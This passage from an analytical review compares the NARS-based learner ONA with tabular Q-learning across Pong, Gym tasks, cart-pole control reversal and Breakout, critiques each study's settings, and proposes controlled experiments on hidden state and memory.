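
The Q-learner's discount factor may be another reason it did not find this policy. Hammer set it to 0.1, so a reward loses 90 percent of its value with each step of delay. Suppose the ball is aligned with the bat and will arrive on the third step from now, and that stopping secures the hit and its reward of 1, while drifting loses both. The choice then changes the return by only 0.01, compared with 0.81 if the discount factor were 0.9.

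A difference of 0.01 is hard to detect because the table is noisy. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, which Hammer used, an entry never settles. If a hit immediately follows an action on 5 percent of its uses, the entry varies around 0.05 with a standard deviation of

√[ 0.1/(2 − 0.1) × 0.05 × 0.95 ] = 0.05

if one ignores the small bootstrapped part. The noise is five times as large as the benefit of stopping.

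Hammer's traces, which should help with delayed rewards, faded almost at once. With λ = 0.8, each trace shrinks to 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent of its value per step, so an action two steps before a hit receives 0.64 percent of the correction. ONA also reduces evidence with distance, but much less. With the illustrative decay factor of 0.8 used earlier, a rule whose outcome comes two steps later receives 64 percent of the evidence. ONA's window of 20 events covers about ten steps if each step adds one observation and one operation.

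This explanation also fits the game without "stop". When the ball is close and to the left, "left" may produce a hit on the next step and "right" will not. A short-sighted learner can discover this from immediate rewards, whereas stopping early under a falling ball is rewarded only later.

The low discount factor is another reason to doubt that the Markov violation does much harm here. Bootstrapping spreads errors from ambiguous observations to other entries, but with γ = 0.1 it adds only a tenth of the next entry to each target, or about 0.005 if entries are around 0.05. The hidden motion can still distort the entry for "nothing" directly, because that entry averages over moving and resting bats, but most of the damage described in the earlier sections needs a larger γ.

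Hammer's own explanation partly supports this. He writes that looking for patterns in a sliding window is less restrictive than updating a table from the current and last state. His argument is about assigning credit to earlier actions, but a Q-learner with a higher discount factor and longer traces would also assign credit further back. Hammer reports no scores for other settings.

ONA had another advantage because it learns about every event it can predict. It could learn that "left" leads to "ball aligned" each time the bat caught up with the ball, even if no hit followed, while the Q-learner learns only from hits. If the bat catches up five times for every hit, ONA gets five times as much practice at aligning as at hitting. This advantage comes from having an intermediate goal and would also exist in a fully Markovian game.

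Hammer also argues that automata like those of Gaon and Brafman could not fix the problem in Pong, because the side effect comes from an action and is not part of an observable state. But an automaton can read actions as well as observations, so three states, for a bat that is moving left, moving right or resting, are enough to track the bat's motion from the commands. Combined with the three observations, they give nine labels and a table of 36 entries. Hammer did not run a Q-learner with such a table, so his results do not show how much the missing information hurt the Q-learner's performance.

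### Seven tasks with other settings

Two further comparisons use standard environments from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. Beikmohammadi (2022), in *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning*, ran ONA and tabular Q-learning once on each of seven tasks for 100,000 steps. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson repeated the comparison with ten runs per task and searched a grid of settings for the Q-learner. They used the configuration that did best on average across all tasks, so the Q-learner did not get the best settings for each task.

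The pattern of results was the same in both studies:

| Task | What the agent observes | Better learner |
|---|---|---|
| CliffWalking | its exact position | Q-learning |
| Taxi | positions of taxi and passenger, and the destination | Q-learning |
| FrozenLake, small and large, not slippery | its exact position | ONA |
| FrozenLake, small and large, slippery | its exact position | ONA |
| Flappy Bird | distance to the next pipe, height relative to the gap | Q-learning |

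In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The small map has 16 cells and the large one has 64. On slippery ice, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, and otherwise to either side. ONA solved the slippery versions, but Q-learning did not reliably solve them. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson conclude that NARS is particularly promising for non-deterministic problems.

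Tasks with random outcomes can still be Markovian, and these are, because the agent sees its exact cell and the odds of slipping don't depend on how it got there. ONA's best results therefore come from tasks that satisfy the Markov assumption, even though its supposed advantage is that it doesn't need that assumption.

The learning rate in the single-run study may explain why Q-learning had trouble. Beikmohammadi kept it constant at 0.7, so the latest update makes up 70 percent of a Q-table entry and the latest two make up 91 percent. On slippery ice, an entry then mostly reflects where the agent happened to slide on its last one or two attempts. ONA averages over all its attempts, as a Q-learner would with a learning rate of 1/n for the nth attempt.

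Exploration was another handicap. In that study the chance of a random action after n episodes was

ε = 0.01 + 0.99 · e^(−0.01n)

which is 37 percent after 100 episodes and less than 2 percent after 500. FrozenLake episodes can be short because falling into a hole ends them. If they last ten steps on average, exploration has almost stopped after 5,000 of the 100,000 steps. The only reward is 1 at the goal, so a Q-learner that has not reached the goal by then may have nothing but zeros in its table. ONA keeps trying random operations until it has a strong rule, and both studies also made it act at random whenever it suggested no operation. Beikmohammadi and Magnusson mention this difference as a possible cause of ONA's success.

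The tasks that favoured Q-learning have problems too. In CliffWalking, the reward is −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff. In Taxi, it is −1 for each step, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off, and +20 for a delivery. The Q-learner received all these rewards. ONA received a single event when it completed the task and nothing for a fall or an illegal pickup, yet reward was one of the two measures of success. ONA's rewards on these tasks may be lower simply because it received no information about the penalties.

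Flappy Bird is the only one of the seven tasks with obviously missing information. The player taps to make a bird flap through gaps between pipes. The observation omits the bird's vertical speed, so a bird that has just flapped and one that is falling can look the same at the same height. Q-learning did better than ONA on this task, so ONA does not always do better when the Markov property fails.

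It is hard to give this result much weight because the two programs received different observations. ONA received distance and height as separate numbers, such as 138 and −4. The Q-learner received the sum of their absolute values, in this case 142. That label also covers 138 and 4, which puts the bird on the opposite side of the gap's height, and 130 and 12. The Q-learner won despite this more ambiguous description. But the game rewards the player for every step it survives and has no natural finish, so it is unclear what ONA's completion event could have taught it. Beikmohammadi's plots of successful episodes omit Flappy Bird.

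Like Hammer's games, these experiments do not test the main feature that sets NARS apart from a table. Wang and Hammer argue that a system can hold several partial statements about a situation at once. Taxi would suit this well, because 19 separate statements, one for each of the five rows, five columns, five passenger locations and four destinations, could describe all 404 reachable states. But ONA received each combination as one event, as the Q-learner received it as one state, and had to gather evidence for each one separately.

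### When the controls reverse

The cart-pole comparison is closer to an experiment on hidden information. The learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and an attempt fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the centre. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) trained each learner until it averaged 195 steps per attempt over 100 attempts. They then reversed the controls, so the command for left pushed the cart right. Once the learner had mastered the reversed task, they restored the original controls.

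All the learners received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. In the basic condition, they were not told which way the controls worked. The same action in the same observed situation therefore had opposite effects before and after the controls were reversed, which violates the Markov property over the experiment as a whole. In a second condition, an added signal showed whether the controls were reversed, so the same learner could be compared with and without the missing variable.

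Eberding and colleagues report results with and without the signal for three learners: ONA, an actor-critic method, and a double deep Q-network (a neural-network version of Q-learning). The signal helped all three. ONA's improvement suggests that it depends on a description that contains the relevant information, since otherwise it should have gained little from the signal. Tabular Q-learning and a policy-gradient learner never met the success criterion with the signal. Eberding and colleagues suspect unsuitable settings, and the signal also doubles the number of labels in the Q-table.

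In the basic condition, every learner's performance collapsed when the controls reversed without warning. Eberding and colleagues report that only ONA performed about as well in the last phase as in the first, and that tabular Q-learning and the double deep Q-network met the success criterion faster after each switch than before it. Because the first finding is about performance and the second is about speed, neither establishes which method adapts best.

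This experiment tests rare change more than partial observability. The hidden variable switches twice in a run, when the learner has mastered the task, so a learner that adapts quickly can handle each switch by relearning. Relearning is far too slow for Pong, where the hidden motion of the bat can change at any step.

The comparison between learners is also uneven. ONA had an extra action, which applied no force. Its results come from 5 runs, compared with 30 for most of the others in the basic condition and 10 for the actor-critic. Eberding and colleagues justify the small number by saying ONA behaves deterministically, but they also describe its early exploration as partly random.

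Even the two learners that needed discrete observations received different ones. The Q-learner's table had 12 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 2,592 labels, while ONA had 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. Despite having more labels overall, the Q-learner had coarser ones for the cart's speed. Each of its six speed ranges was almost 7 metres per second wide, so a cart moving right at 0.1 metres per second got the same label as one moving at 1. ONA's ranges had boundaries at −0.3, 0 and 0.3, which separated those two speeds. In effect, the designers hid different amounts of information from the two learners, in addition to the reversal.

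### One remembered state or two

*Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (Kolonin, 2026) varies the memory of a system that learns to play the Atari game Breakout. Like NARS, the system learns from counted experience and avoids hidden neural representations, but it is not a version of NARS. It stores transitions from a short sequence of states to the next state, with a utility and an evidence count for each transition. Each state contains the horizontal positions of the ball and paddle, the last action and, by default, any feedback received.

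Kolonin calls the learning rule "global feedback". The program raises the utility of every transition since the last feedback by the same amount when the player breaks a brick, and lowers all of those utilities when the player loses a life. The rule does not bootstrap, so it resembles learning from whole outcomes with no discount for delay.

The context size, which is the length of the stored sequence, determines how much history the learner can use. In Kolonin's first experiment, the context size was 1. A scripted player, which moved the paddle according to the ball's position, played 100 games, and the learner stored the transitions from those games. The scripted player averaged 553 out of a maximum of 864. The learner then played 100 games using this stored experience without further learning and averaged 544. When it kept learning from both kinds of feedback, it averaged 787.

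When learning from scratch with a context size of 1, the learner never reached high scores. With a context size of 2, most runs of 1,000 games averaged between 15 and 60, but in a few, scores rose above 400 after several hundred games and stayed there. Kolonin attributes this to the learner needing two consecutive states to tell which way the ball is moving.

That explanation cannot be complete, since the learner with a context size of 1 had played well after seeing good play. It could store a good policy based on single states but did not find one by itself. Similarly, in Pong a good memoryless policy exists but is hard to discover. Extra history seems to help the learner find good behaviour, perhaps because it makes the consequences of an action more consistent.

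The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the scores. The early runs used uncontrolled random seeds. In a later, systematic experiment with a context size of 2, thirty seeds gave average scores between 3 and 30 over 1,000 games. Kolonin then used the best of these seeds to compare context sizes of 1, 2 and 3. Because that seed was chosen for its score with a context size of 2, the comparison favours that size.

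The same search compared ranking transitions by utility times evidence count with ranking them by utility alone. Utility alone did better, although the learner still used minimum counts to decide which experiences to consider. Evidence counts may therefore be useful even if they do not improve the ranking in every task.

Kolonin compares his learner with published scores rather than running the other methods. In later runs of 5,000 games with fixed seeds, his averages included 120 after 30 million frames and 196 after 41 million, compared with 168 for an early deep Q-network and 31 for a human player. R2D2, a recurrent agent, scored 837 to 864 in its own published tests. These scores are not strictly comparable because Kolonin's program receives the ball and paddle positions from a hand-written image processor, while the neural networks learn from raw pixels. He acknowledges that this may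 be an unfair advantage.

### Causal rules in grid worlds

A newer program, the Non-Axiomatic Causal Explorer (NACE), uses the frequency and confidence values of NARS to learn how individual cells of a grid world change. It extends AIRIS, an earlier rule learner by Berick Cook, and explores by seeking situations where its knowledge is weak. *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning and Causal Explorative System (NARCES)* (Isaev, 2025) reports that NACE needs considerably less data than most leading reinforcement learning models in Minigrid, a collection of small grid tasks, and still earns respectable rewards. *NACE*, a software package that reimplements the program, also describes it as extremely sample-efficient.

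The project page *Non-Axiomatic Causal Explorer* lists eight demonstration worlds. In one, the agent collects batteries and picks up keys to get through doors. In others, it plays Pong, plays soccer, or gathers salad while a cat wanders around. According to the page, the program supports partial observability, so it would be a good candidate for a test with hidden information.

High data efficiency does not by itself show that NACE handles a missing state better. A program that learns one rule about how a door cell changes can apply it to every door on the grid, while a learner that uses a table must learn about each position separately. The program would have this advantage even if the full state were visible. NACE also represents the world as a two-dimensional array of cells. An array that keeps the contents of cells after they go out of sight is a form of memory, much like the rebuilt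 states of the first view. Finding out what the evidence counts contribute would require giving another learner the same array.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The cart-pole and Breakout studies changed how much a learner could see or remember, but neither compared ONA with a properly tuned Q-learner under the same conditions. Hammer's Pong is the best starting point because the gap is large and the game is small enough to run hundreds of times.

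The experiment should vary only how much information is hidden. At each step, the game could reveal the bat's motion with probability p. With p = 0 the agent plays Hammer's original game, and with p = 1 it always knows whether the bat is moving left, moving right or resting. Both programs would receive the same observations at every value of p. If the hidden motion causes ONA's lead, the lead should shrink as p rises and disappear when p is 1.

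Even at p = 1, the observation leaves out the ball's height and direction. A Markovian control experiment needs a simpler game, such as one where balls drop straight down on a grid with seven columns and five rows. The ball's position, the bat's position and the bat's motion then give 7 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 735 states, which a table can hold. The programs would play this game once with the full state and once with only "left", "right" or "aligned".

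Each rival explanation for the gap in Pong predicts that a different change will close it:

| Possible cause of ONA's lead | Change to make | What should happen if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden motion of the bat | Add the last movement command to the Q-learner's label | Q-learning catches up |
| Low discount and short traces | Try γ from 0.1 to 0.99 and λ from 0 to 1 | Q-learning catches up at higher values |
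| Bootstrapping | Replace Q-learning with Monte Carlo learning at the same γ | Monte Carlo learning catches up |
| Practice at aligning the bat | Switch off ONA's subgoals | ONA falls back |
| Continued random actions | Score both programs with exploration off | The gap narrows |

More than one of these causes may be at work, so experiments should also combine the changes. The most important combination is a Q-learner with the last movement command and a high discount factor, because it has the missing information and gives later rewards enough weight to make use of it. The last action alone would be a useful extra baseline but would not be enough, because it can be "nothing" while the bat is still moving.

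A fair comparison requires the same search over ONA's decision threshold, decay factor and amount of negative evidence as over the Q-learner's settings. The search should use different random seeds from the final comparison, so that neither program wins because its settings happened to suit those seeds.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 10 runs per program give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19, as large as Hammer's, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 35 runs, and a difference of 0.05 takes about 140. Twenty combinations of γ and λ with 35 runs of 10,000 steps each come to 7 million updates of a 12-entry table, which a laptop can handle easily.

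A memoryless policy already plays Pong well, so Pong alone cannot show how ONA performs when memory is essential. A second task should require memory and let the experimenter control how much. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a task that could serve as a model. The agent has to fetch a key and take it through a door, but its observations don't show whether it has the key. The length of the shortest path from the key to the goal determines how long the agent must remember. A deep Q-network found the optimal policy in all ten runs when given state descriptions learned from the agent's history.

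In a corridor task, the key is at the left end, the door is at the right end, and the agent starts in between and sees only which cell it is in. It must go left from its starting cell before it has the key and right from that cell afterwards, so no deterministic memoryless policy works. The experimenter can lengthen the corridor from 4 steps to 8, 16 and 32. Every learner should receive a signal only when it opens the door, so that ONA's goal event and the Q-learner's reward carry the same information.

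ONA should be tested in two versions, one with single-event preconditions and one with longer sequences. The single-event version may solve the shortest corridor, since a fading memory of the key cell can still support "right" for a few steps, but it will probably fail as the distance grows. The sequence version should handle longer corridors, but only until the key pickup drops out of its window, after about ten steps if each step adds two events. A Q-learner with one extra bit that records whether it has visited the key cell should solve every length, given enough exploration. A recurrent agent should too if it can learn to retain that information, though it may need far more experience.

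The corridor would also show how quickly agents with different kinds of memory learn. If ONA with sequences solved the short corridors in a few hundred steps and the recurrent agent needed a million, ONA would be the better choice for small tasks with short delays, regardless of its assumptions about states. If a Q-learner with a two-step window did as well as ONA, the advantage would come from remembering two steps, not from reasoning with evidence.
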